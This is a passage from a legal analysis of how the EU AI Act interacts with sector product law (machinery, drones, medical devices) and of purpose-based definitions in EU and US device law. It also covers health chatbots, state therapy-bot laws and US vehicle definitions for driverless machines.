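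A delivery drone might use AI to spot and avoid power lines, and be large enough to need certification by aviation authorities. The software would then be high-risk under the AI Act, because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside check. Today, however, only aviation law governs its safety. The authorities can refuse to certify an unsafe drone, but aviation law has no equivalent of the AI Act's requirements on training data. To add one, the Commission would have to change the detailed rules it makes under the EU's civil aviation regulation. It had not done so by July 2026, when the legislature wrote that the Section B laws would take in the AI requirements "in due course".

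Some of this delay comes from the timetable, because Articles 102 to 110 have applied only since 27 July 2026 and the Commission had no duty to take the AI Act's requirements into account before then. The link to aviation law was also incomplete. The Commission makes aviation rules under many separate articles, and the AI Act had inserted this duty into only some of them. The July regulation added it to seven more, and the legislature called this a technical correction.

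Much as with the drone, the Commission has to set the AI requirements for an automated lane-keeping system through the car regulations.

These exclusions are deliberate, and the products are still regulated. A certified drone probably gets closer scrutiny before sale than many products in Section A, but it will get no scrutiny designed for software that has learned from data until the Commission provides it.

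### The fight over the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the bill that became the July regulation. The proposal was mainly meant to postpone the high-risk duties, and it did not move any product out of Section A. According to the *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* of MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association, the proposal reaffirmed that the AI Act applies across all sectors.

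The European Parliament proposed a more radical change in the position it adopted on 26 March 2026. Amendment 44 would have abolished Section A and moved every law in it to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), a summary by a Portuguese technology institute. The laws on toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices would have joined those on cars and drones in Section B.

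*What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), written the day after the deal, gives the fullest account of what followed. Most member states had little sympathy for Parliament's demand. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, took it up personally and lobbied other governments and the Commission, disregarding the Social Democrats in his own coalition. The Commission was firmly opposed at first but began to soften. Talks broke down about a week before the deal, and by the second attempt Germany had won over France and Italy. In the early hours of 7 May, the negotiators reached a deal that moved only one of the twelve laws in Section A, the one on machinery.

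Time pressure probably shaped this result. If no new law had been in force by 2 August 2026, the original duties for the first group of high-risk systems would have begun without standards to follow, which hardly anyone wanted. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council of member states approved it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

Industry argued that because product makers already analyse risks and write technical documentation under their sector's law, a second set of rules would add cost but little safety. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (2026), MedTech Europe denied that Parliament was weakening the requirements for medical devices. It said the duties would remain and makers would have one route to compliance instead of two.

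The AI Act already deals with part of the duplication. Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) let makers build its risk and quality work into the systems they already run for their sector's law. The legislature also holds that the two sets of rules address different risks. Recital 37 lists bias, unpredictable model behaviour and vulnerability to attack among the risks that the AI Act covers in addition to those in sector law. Testing a boiler for leaks does not test its software for any of these. Industry therefore has a stronger case against paperwork and overlapping inspections than against the requirements themselves.

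Critics mainly worried about delay and fragmentation. Parliament's plan left the AI requirements to future sector rules with no set date, so in Caroli's view whole sectors would have faced legal uncertainty until the Commission acted. Caroli also expected inconsistent AI rules across sectors and a heavy workload for the Commission and the standards bodies, which were still finishing the standards for the horizontal Act.

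After two years, the original Section B laws still had only a promise of AI requirements, which supports the worry about delay. The evidence on fragmentation is thinner because so few sector rules exist to compare. Still, a duty only to take the requirements into account lets each sector depart from them in its own way. Fragmentation would mostly burden firms that sell one AI component to several industries. A supplier of camera software for lifts, toys and boats must meet one set of AI requirements under Section A and might have to meet three under Section B. Product makers complain that they face two laws for one product, and moving everything to sector law would have reduced that burden partly by shifting it to their suppliers.

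### Terms of the machinery move

Machinery makers got the transfer, but with conditions the other eight laws lack. Under the July regulation, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains the health and safety requirements every machine must meet. It must do this through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under a power given to it in an EU law. The additions must reflect all of Section 2 of the AI Act's high-risk chapter, as well as the Act's articles on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties start for Section A products.

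To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission has to adopt the rules by about the start of April 2028, because Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act and either can extend that by two more. Makers will want to see the rules well before then. In the meantime, if there are AI standards under the AI Act but none yet under the Machinery Regulation, a machine whose maker follows the AI Act standards is presumed to comply.

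A camera system that stops an industrial robot when a person enters its work area, and that keeps learning from what it sees, falls under the Machinery Directive of 2006 until 20 January 2027 and under the Machinery Regulation from that date. Because the regulation requires an outside check of such a component, the system is high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act's requirements don't apply to it. The regulation has a few rules on self-evolving software, for example that the software must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space of movement. Requirements equivalent to the AI Act's are due in August 2028 through the Commission's delegated acts, but there is no sign that the Commission had adopted any such acts by early December 2026.

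If the Commission adopts the delegated acts on time, moving machinery out of Section A opens no gap, because the AI Act would not have placed duties on the camera's maker before August 2028 either. The legislature set the date "to avoid a legal gap". But the regulation has no fallback if the acts are late. Machinery would not return to Section A in the meantime, and the camera system would have to meet only the 2023 machinery rules.

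Some duties will not transfer even if everything goes to plan. Article 26 of the AI Act requires firms that use high-risk systems to put competent people in charge of overseeing them. The delegated acts do not have to reflect that article, so the factory running the robot will not have this duty, although workplace safety law still binds it as an employer. It is also uncertain how well machinery rules fit risks that have little to do with injury. If the camera often fails to recognise people in wheelchairs, that is both discrimination and a safety defect, and a list of health and safety requirements can deal with it. But a machinery annex is poorly suited to address a camera that records how long each worker stands idle, so data protection and employment law would have to cover that.

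### Article 2(13) and the new dates

For the eleven laws still in Section A, the negotiators agreed on a more limited concession, the new Article 2(13). It allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties for particular high-risk products, but only if the sector law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question and the limitation does not reduce the overall protection the AI Act provides. The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying which systems benefit, which duties are limited, how far and on what conditions.

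The Commission can limit only the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which cover the technical requirements and most obligations of makers and sellers. The duties of firms that use high-risk systems begin at Article 26, so the Commission cannot limit them.

Article 2(13) and Section B both replace AI Act duties with sector law, but they have opposite defaults. If the Commission does nothing, a lift maker under Article 2(13) must comply with the AI Act in full, while the maker of a Section B product has no AI-specific duties. Delay therefore hurts industry in the first case and the public in the second. Article 2(13) seems the better answer to the duplication complaint, because someone must show that the rules overlap before sector law replaces the AI Act's duties.

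How much the Commission will cut from the AI Act's requirements depends on how strictly it reads "equivalent". Medical device law has its own rules on quality systems and monitoring after sale, so the AI Act's requirements in those areas are likely candidates. Lift law seems to have nothing that could replace the AI Act's requirements on training data.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The July regulation takes effect. The duty to take AI requirements into account begins for the original eight Section B laws |
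| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with Section A laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's delegated acts under Article 2(13) |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for high-risk uses under Article 6(2), such as screening job applicants (first planned for August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI in Section A products (first planned for August 2027). AI requirements for machinery must apply |

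Parliament and the Council have up to six months to object to an act under Article 2(13). An act adopted on the last permitted day might therefore not take effect until February 2028, half a year before the duties it limits begin to apply.

The starting dates also limit what the Act covers. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to Recital 39, this applies to a type and model, so one unit lawfully sold in time is enough. A toy company that sells the first unit of an AI toy in July 2028 could therefore keep making the same toy for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives makers a reason to launch before the deadline and leave the design alone afterwards. That may be hard with software, since most products receive updates, and someone will have to decide which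 updates count as a significant change of design. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

### A medical device bill that would amend the AI Act

In December 2025, weeks after proposing an Omnibus that kept Section A of the list of laws in Annex I of the AI Act intact, the European Commission proposed to take medical devices out of that section. The change is in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would mainly revise the EU's two device regulations, one for medical devices in general and one for in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood).

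The Commission proposed the reform mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The two regulations, which took effect in 2021 and 2022, required much stricter evidence from makers, and few notified bodies were ready to assess it. By the time of the proposal, 51 bodies could work under the general regulation and 19 under the one for diagnostics. The EU had repeatedly extended the transitional periods to prevent shortages, and they now end between December 2027 and December 2029, depending on the device. The Commission considers several of the requirements "disproportionate to the actual risks". The AI Act's duties for products start in August 2028, in the middle of this backlog, and would add work for many of the same makers and notified bodies. That added work is a better argument for relief than duplication in general, but it supports a later date at least as well as a permanent transfer.

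According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, both device regulations would move to Section B, the AI Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems would cease to apply to devices, and the Commission would have to take those requirements into account. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, adds that a high-risk requirement would then apply to a device only if a Commission act explicitly said so. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD is somewhat more optimistic. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that he expects the AI requirements in effect to move into the device regulations' own list of safety requirements. On the law firms' reading, the Commission would decide whether that happens, and the bill resembles the arrangement for drones more than the one for machinery.

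Software that examines a photograph of a mole and advises a doctor whether to send the patient to a specialist illustrates what the change would do. Device law sorts products by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs a diagnosis is currently in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes must be assessed by a notified body. The mole software is therefore high-risk, because it meets the outside-check condition and device law is in Section A. From August 2028 its maker will have to show, among other things, that the training photographs were suitable for the patients the software will be used on, including those with dark skin.

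If medical devices move to Section B, their software would stay in the same class, a notified body would still assess it under device law, and it would still count as high-risk. But the AI Act's rules on training data, logs and human oversight would no longer apply unless the Commission wrote them into device law. The maker would still need clinical evidence that the software works, and a good assessor would ask which patients took part in the tests. These checks would serve part of the purpose of the data rules, but they would not oblige the maker to examine the training data itself.

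A change of class could have a larger effect than a move to Section B, which removes the AI Act's requirements but leaves the device check in place. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal relaxes the classification rules for certain devices. This may extend to some software, depending on the final wording. If the mole software dropped to class I, where makers of most devices certify their own products, it would no longer meet the outside-check condition and so would not be high-risk. This would happen even if Parliament and the Council refused to amend Annex I, because references between EU laws follow later amendments to the laws they cite. The software would also lose its notified body under device law.

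Anyone voting to amend Annex I of the AI Act knows that the vote concerns AI, but a vote on whether an app should be in class I or class IIa is about notified bodies, fees and waiting times, so its effect on the AI Act can go undiscussed.

Medical devices were still in Section A in early December 2026. The Omnibus had left them there after the Council insisted on keeping the AI Act and the device regulations in parallel. On 3 December Parliament's public health committee voted on the device bill. It largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day the TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, warned that exceptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The warning suggests that the committee kept the AI part of the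 bill.

Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text. Until they do, the maker of the mole software has to prepare for requirements that may never apply to it. Similarly, the Commission must decide by August 2027 which AI Act duties to limit for Section A products, even though medical devices may leave Section A soon afterwards.

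## Medical devices and software whose maker claims no medical purpose

A software firm can sometimes leave the AI Act's high-risk category just by changing what it says its product is for, while moving medical devices from one section of Annex I to another takes a vote in Parliament. Article 6(1) covers medical software only if the software is a medical device, and EU device law defines a device by the purpose its maker intends. US law uses a similar test with different exceptions.

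### The EU definition and Rule 11

Under Regulation 2017/745, the EU's general device law, a medical device is an instrument, program or other article that its maker intends people to use for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. As in the AI Act, the maker's own statements determine the intended purpose. In device law, these include the clinical evaluation (the maker's assessment of the evidence that the device works). *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory when intended for ice lollies, while the same stick is a medical device when intended for holding down a patient's tongue.

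The EU's Court of Justice confirmed the approach in 2012. Brain Products, a German firm, wanted to stop a competitor from selling equipment that recorded the brain's electrical activity but was not certified as a medical device. The competitor replied that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. The Court held that such equipment is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

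Under the preamble to the 2017 regulation, software for general purposes is not a device even if hospitals use it, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. Legislators therefore excluded general-purpose software deliberately, but in 2017 they were probably thinking of spreadsheets and word processors.

A disclaimer doesn't settle whether software is a medical device, because regulators assess the declared purpose and can compare it with the rest of the sales material. Small design choices can also affect the classification. Marsfeldt and colleagues, a team of designers and legal scholars, worked through ten such choices for a chatbot that supports people after a stroke. Regulators will probably treat the chatbot as a well-being app if it answers general questions about strokes, but if it tailors its answers to the patient's own condition, they may conclude that it recommends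 treatment, which would make it a device.

For software that is a device, Rule 11 of the regulation usually determines the class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, such as the mole software, is in class IIa unless a wrong decision could cause serious harm. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if errors in monitoring vital signs could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I, and Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a calculator that works out when a user is fertile.

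A fertility calculator that used AI would not be high-risk under Article 6(1), because it would be class I software, which makers certify themselves. The requirement for an outside check excludes much less medical software than the definition of a medical device does, since Rule 11 puts nearly all software that informs decisions about a patient in class IIa or above, where an outside check is required. The pending reform of device law could change that.

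### The US definition and what Congress removed from it

The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also defines a device by purpose. Section 201(h) covers instruments, machines and similar articles intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, judges intent objectively, so it can consider a product's design and distribution as well as the maker's claims.

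In 2016 Congress removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a device, in what is now section 520(o): running a clinic's administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping electronic patient records, storing or displaying test results, and supporting clinicians' decisions. The FDA can bring a function of the last three kinds back under the Act by formal order if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse consequences for health, but it has no such power over lifestyle software.

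FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's reading of the four criteria that decision support must meet to escape the definition:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
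4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The mole software fails the four criteria because it analyses an image. A program that warns a doctor about interactions between two drugs can meet all of them. Software that advises patients or carers cannot, because Congress limited the exclusion to advice for professionals. The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions fails the independent-review criterion, because a clinician probably has no time to check the reasoning and people under pressure rely too much on automated suggestions.

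The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions with arguably no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The new version is more lenient towards software that gives a doctor one answer instead of a list of options. The FDA still considers such software a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now applies enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the Act's requirements. This covers, for example, a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood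 test. The FDA will still regulate the program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

Enforcement discretion and the statutory exclusion in section 520(o) both spare the maker an FDA review, but discretion is easier to withdraw. The FDA describes its enforcement discretion in non-binding guidance, and in January it changed that policy without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call unusual in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. If an AI law borrowed the federal definition of a device, it would cover a program under enforcement discretion, which is still a device, while a program excluded by section 520(o) would be outside both laws.

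The FDA reissued its guidance on general wellness products on the same day in January. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, such as a step counter, is not a device if its purpose is unrelated to disease. Congress did not exclude wellness hardware from the device definition, so the FDA handles it through enforcement discretion. The revised policy may give more room to some wearables with sensors but also introduces new ambiguities, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026).

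Consumer safety law generally excludes anything that is a device under section 201(h), as noted in a footnote to FDA's *General Wellness* (2026). If a wellness wristband is legally a device, the Consumer Product Safety Commission therefore has limited power over it, and the FDA has chosen not to use its power. The FDA can still consult the commission about which of them is responsible.

### One symptom checker, three marketing claims

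Suppose a firm builds an AI app that asks users about their symptoms, lists likely causes and advises how soon to see a doctor. The firm considers three ways of selling the same code.

| The maker's claim | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| "Learn about common symptoms. Not medical advice" | Probably not a device if the regulator accepts the claim, so not high-risk | Unclear. The FDA could look past the claim to the app's design |
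| "Find out what may be wrong and whether to see a doctor" | Device in class IIa or higher, so high-risk | Device, but the FDA may not enforce the requirements |
| "Helps doctors consider possible diagnoses" | Device in class IIa or higher, so high-risk | Not a device if it meets the four criteria |

In the EU, Rule 11 covers information for decisions about diagnosis, whether the app gives it to patients or doctors. The class could be higher than IIa, since an app that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion could contribute to a death.

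In the US, the version for patients is a device. However, a separate FDA policy on mobile apps lists functions for which the agency uses enforcement discretion. One is software that turns a checklist of common symptoms into possible conditions and advice on when to see a doctor. The FDA had simple questionnaires in mind, and it is unclear whether the policy covers a language model that can discuss anything.

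The version for doctors falls outside the US definition only if doctors can review the basis for its suggestions. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis by generative AI, argues that language models cannot meet this condition. A model's explanation is another output and need not reflect how the model reached its answer, and its citations may be invented or irrelevant. On that view, a language model would be a device even if a simple rule-based program giving identical advice was not. The FDA asks for less. It recommends a plain description of the method, the data and the validation results, and of what is known and unknown about the patient. A developer could supply much of that for a language model.

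The "not medical advice" version is the hardest to classify, because the app still tells individual users what may be wrong with them. A European regulator could decide that the disclaimer contradicts what the product does, although the law defines intended purpose by what the maker states. Article 6(2) of the AI Act separately makes emergency patient triage a high-risk use, even if the software isn't a medical device, but this rule also depends on what the maker intends. Under Article 25, a hospital that uses a general chatbot for emergency triage would take over the maker's duties.

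### Chatbots that answer medical questions

General-purpose chatbots raise the same problem on a much larger scale. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can use a person's uploaded health records to explain test results and help prepare for appointments. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA had revised its two guidance documents the day before the launch without directly addressing consumer health chatbots.

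In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the disclaimer should not protect OpenAI. They point out that the FDA can consider a product's design and what the firm knows about its customers. They argue that if OpenAI knows people will ask about a lingering cough and builds no safeguard against it, diagnosis is part of the intended use.

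Courts may require more than that. In 1980 the federal appeals court in Washington considered whether cigarettes were drugs under a definition that also depends on intended use. It held that consumers' use alone can establish a product's intended use only if they use it almost exclusively that way. People use an ordinary chatbot for recipes, homework and code, so it would fail this test. Martin and Peile have a stronger case against ChatGPT Health, because people use a dedicated health product mainly for health and OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to work with medical records.

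Researchers disagree about how well chatbots judge urgency. A team at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested ChatGPT Health on 60 medical cases from 21 specialties, each in 16 variations. The chatbot recommended too little urgency in 52% of the cases that physicians considered emergencies, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The errors were concentrated in less obvious emergencies, and the chatbot's explanation sometimes mentioned warning signs that its advice did not reflect. By contrast, *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* found that ChatGPT models may be effective at spotting emergencies but are poor at recognising when a person can safely stay at home. Even the two versions that outperformed laypeople identified only half of the cases where staying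 at home was safe. The difference may come from the choice of cases or the versions tested, and both sets of results will soon be out of date.

Device law does not cover most of these conversations, but other laws do. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and injured users can sue. In the EU, chatbot makers must tell people they are talking to a machine, and data protection law gives health data special protection. The EU's new product liability rules count software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. None of these laws requires a check of the medical answers before release.

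Developers fill part of the gap with their own rules. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes OpenAI's published guidelines, under which its models should give medical information but not definitive advice, and treats such rules as self-imposed substitutes for regulation. It notes that they serve the developer's interests, including avoiding lawsuits. The rules discourage models from diagnosing or recommending drugs, but don't similarly discourage them from sending people for more tests, which a health system has to pay for.

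### Do models stay on the non-device side when told to?

The purpose test would matter less if developers could reliably instruct a model to stay within the limits of non-device software. In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output* (*npj Digital Medicine*, March 2025), Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether such instructions work. Weissman explains the study's design in Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*.

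The researchers wrote scenarios in which a clinician describes a patient and asks for advice, then asks again as the patient's condition changes. Each prompt gave GPT-4 or Llama-3 one or several examples of answers that the FDA's guidance would treat as non-device support. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they ran every combination of inputs five times and calculated the share of answers that amounted to device-like support.

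Despite the examples, both models gave device-like support across a broad range of clinical settings, especially in emergencies. In a case of probable cardiac arrest, both advised calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could reasonably do. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested inserting an intravenous catheter, which requires a trained clinician.

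Weissman's team classified the models' answers, but the legal test depends on intended use, so the study does not show that the models were legally devices. It found only that a developer's instructions did not keep the answers within the non-device limits. The cases were simulations and both models are now old. The FDA has since changed its guidance, so some answers that recommended a single treatment might now qualify for enforcement discretion. The result for emergencies would probably stand, because the FDA still excludes urgent decisions from non-device support. That rule assumes that clinicians cannot adequately review advice in an emergency. Weissman doubts this and says the assumption needs testing.

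In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) examined the advice itself, using newer models. They put 19 mental health cases to 41 models from eight developers, with each case told in three versions, by a clinician, a relative and the person affected. They asked five questions about each version, three times each, which produced 35,055 answers. They did not tell the models to stay within the FDA's limits, so they did not repeat Weissman's test.

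Many models gave clinicians advice resembling a colleague's consultation and gave lay users simpler, hedged advice. This partly matches the FDA's greater concern about software for patients, although hedging doesn't take a treatment recommendation outside the device definition if the maker intends the advice. Flathers and colleagues also had 29 of the models rate lists of treatments for the same cases. When a user asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, models more often recommended options they had rated below zero as initial choices, though usually with conditions attached. Flathers and colleagues set no answer key because experts disagree about many of these treatments, so the audit describes the models' recommendations without scoring their quality.

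### What the FDA has left open

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposed judging risk by how independently a function acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. As Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out, the paper doesn't explain which functions are devices, so a chatbot maker cannot tell whether the scheme would apply to its product. The FDA says on its page for the paper that it changes no policy and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

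Patients, providers and firms sent the FDA hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two measures of risk but asked the FDA not to apply the word "device" to functions outside the statutory definition. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. MedTech Dive reported after the August paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

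### The case for a purpose test

Legislators had good reasons to define medical devices by purpose. Much of what a chatbot says about pneumonia also appears in textbooks and on health websites. If the definition depended on content instead, publishers and search engines would need a regulator's permission to describe a disease, which in the US would also raise free-speech objections.

Clinicians want room to use products as they see fit, and US law protects a doctor's choice to use a legally marketed device for purposes the maker never claimed. If use alone could turn a product into a medical device, a surgeon who planned an operation with an ordinary drawing program might impose legal duties on the program's maker.

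Regulators also have limited capacity. The EU's notified bodies already struggle to assess the products that makers declare to be medical devices, and they would have more to assess if the rules covered every general program a patient might consult.

But these reasons fit products whose makers can't see how they are used after sale. A chatbot company runs the service and can change its answers overnight, and OpenAI acknowledges that users routinely ask about health. The textbook comparison is also weaker when a chatbot tailors its answers to a person's own records.

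Firms also benefit from a purpose test if they keep their claims vague. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots, none of which had approval from the EU, US or Australian device regulators as of September 2024. Makers presented 59% of them as medical experts, with titles such as "Doctor" or "Therapist" in their names or descriptions. Some of these makers might lose a case about intended purpose, but a regulator would have to bring it first.

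A test based on actual use would be hard to apply, because device reviewers normally check whether a product works for a stated purpose, and a chatbot may be asked any medical question. Weissman suggests that regulators could require makers to restrict models to approved uses, or create a new authorisation for general decision support. He thinks the second would probably be easier for makers, but says nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses. He also suggests treating bystanders and clinicians differently. Much of the emergency advice in his study matched what a bystander should do, such as giving naloxone after an opioid overdose, so a rule that made chatbots refuse all medical questions would also lead to deaths.

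### Mental health chatbots and state therapy laws

Wellness and treatment are especially hard to tell apart in mental health. Under the FDA's wellness policy, an app may claim to help with relaxation or stress, but a claim to treat an anxiety disorder makes it a medical device. Two chatbots could therefore have much the same conversation with an anxious user, even though only one of them is a medical device.

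The FDA put the issue to its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, experts called for a clearer way to tell devices from wellness products, and for a distinction between products that people buy directly and those that a clinician prescribes and oversees. The FDA has cleared conventional software for mental illness, including Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression cleared in 2024. Firms that seek clearance bear costs that makers of wellness apps avoid. Woebot Health, an early maker of therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

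*If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (2025) argues that regulators should treat language models as medical devices if they provide therapy-like functions, and points to documented harms, including suicides. Regulators would then classify a product by its function instead of its maker's claims. This would close the gap for companion apps, but regulators would have to decide when a general chatbot performs such a function, since a user can turn almost any conversation into something like therapy.

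Some US states have bypassed device law by borrowing from the rules on licensed professions. An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health, and ties "licensed professional" to existing state licenses, such as those for psychologists and social workers. Software cannot hold such a license, so the law in effect bans AI therapists. But it exempts public self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy", and the maker of a companion chatbot will say its product qualifies, so the maker's claims matter again.

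Nevada's 2025 law bars AI providers from representing that a system can provide professional mental health care. It also bars them from making available a system specifically programmed to provide a service that would count as such care if a person provided it. The provider of a therapy chatbot therefore can't avoid the law by dropping the claim. A general-purpose chatbot whose provider makes no such claim might still fall outside both rules, because it was not programmed specifically for therapy.

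A 2025 Utah law can apply to a chatbot even if its supplier denies that it offers therapy. The law covers generative AI that holds conversations similar to those with a licensed therapist, if the supplier represents that the chatbot can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. The law permits such chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts what suppliers do with users' data.

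California uses both methods. One of its 2025 laws extends the rules on protected professional titles to AI, so a chatbot may not imply that it holds a health care licence. Another covers "companion chatbots", which it defines by their ability to hold human-like conversations and meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, even if the operator claims no mental health benefit. Martin and Peile note that the future of many state AI laws is uncertain because President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that authorises the Justice Department to challenge them.

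## Vehicle definitions that assume a human driver

US vehicle law, like device law, defines its subject by what the maker built it for. Title 49 of the U.S. Code defines a motor vehicle as one that moves by mechanical power and is "manufactured primarily for use on public streets, roads, and highways", excluding vehicles that run only on rails. The definition dates from 1966 and doesn't mention a driver, so it covers a car with nobody at the wheel. The human driver is introduced later, in the safety standards for motor vehicles and state definitions of an "autonomous vehicle".

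### Machines outside the federal definition

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards, investigates defects and can require recalls, but only for motor vehicles and their equipment.

The word "primarily" excludes machines that can use a road but rarely do. In an October letter, NHTSA (2025) concluded that a refuelling truck built for Calgary's airport was not a motor vehicle, even though someone had once driven it on public roads. The truck's exhaust was so low that a speed bump could damage it when the tank was full. The agency considered whether sellers advertise the vehicle for road use, whether they help buyers register it, whether the same dealers sell motor vehicles, whether it carries a label warning against road use, and whether states or foreign countries are likely to register it. In 1972 the agency had reached the opposite conclusion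 about a refuelling truck that might often use the roads around an airport.

None of the five factors concerns who or what does the driving. A self-driving refuelling truck would be classified the same way as one with a human driver, and a self-driving mine truck probably would be too. Congress drew this line deliberately, and it does limited harm because such machines mostly work among trained staff and workplace safety law applies to them.

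Sidewalk robots that deliver groceries and takeaway meals are a harder case because they move among the public. Most states hold that these robots aren't motor vehicles because they don't travel primarily on streets and roads, according to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Sharing Spaces with Robots*. A delivery vehicle that drives in traffic, such as the Nuro R2, is a motor vehicle and must meet the federal standards or get an exemption.

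Many states have written separate laws for sidewalk robots, and some exclude the robots from the definition of a vehicle. Missouri's law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, says that a delivery robot "shall not be defined as a motor vehicle or a vehicle". FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* reports that Pennsylvania regulates the robot "as a pedestrian". States typically limit speed on sidewalks to about 10 miles per hour, cap the weight between 80 and 1,000 pounds, and require brakes, a label naming the operator and $100,000 of insurance. These rules don't require tests of whether the robot's software recognises a wheelchair user, and few of the laws require a sound to warn blind pedestrians.

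The Louisiana Legislature went further with *House Bill No. 606* (2026), which allows robots weighing up to 500 pounds without cargo to travel at 20 mph along the side of roads with a 55 mph limit. The old law stopped at roads with a 35 mph limit. The bill also removes the requirement to show lights at night. A robot built mainly for road shoulders starts to look like a vehicle "manufactured primarily for use on public streets". A state can't change the federal definition by calling the robot a pedestrian, so NHTSA could still decide that it is a motor vehicle.

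### Standards for the car, none for its driving

The federal standards cover parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. Many of the standards assume a driver with pedals and a steering wheel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). In its own report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) said that the rules on lights, wipers and gear shifting "assume the presence of a human driver" and refer to where the driver sits.

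For decades this left no obvious gap, because the states licensed drivers and wrote the rules of the road while the federal government regulated the car. State transport departments still want that division, according to the AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. But driving software falls on both sides of it, because it is part of the car and also does the job that state examiners used to test people for.

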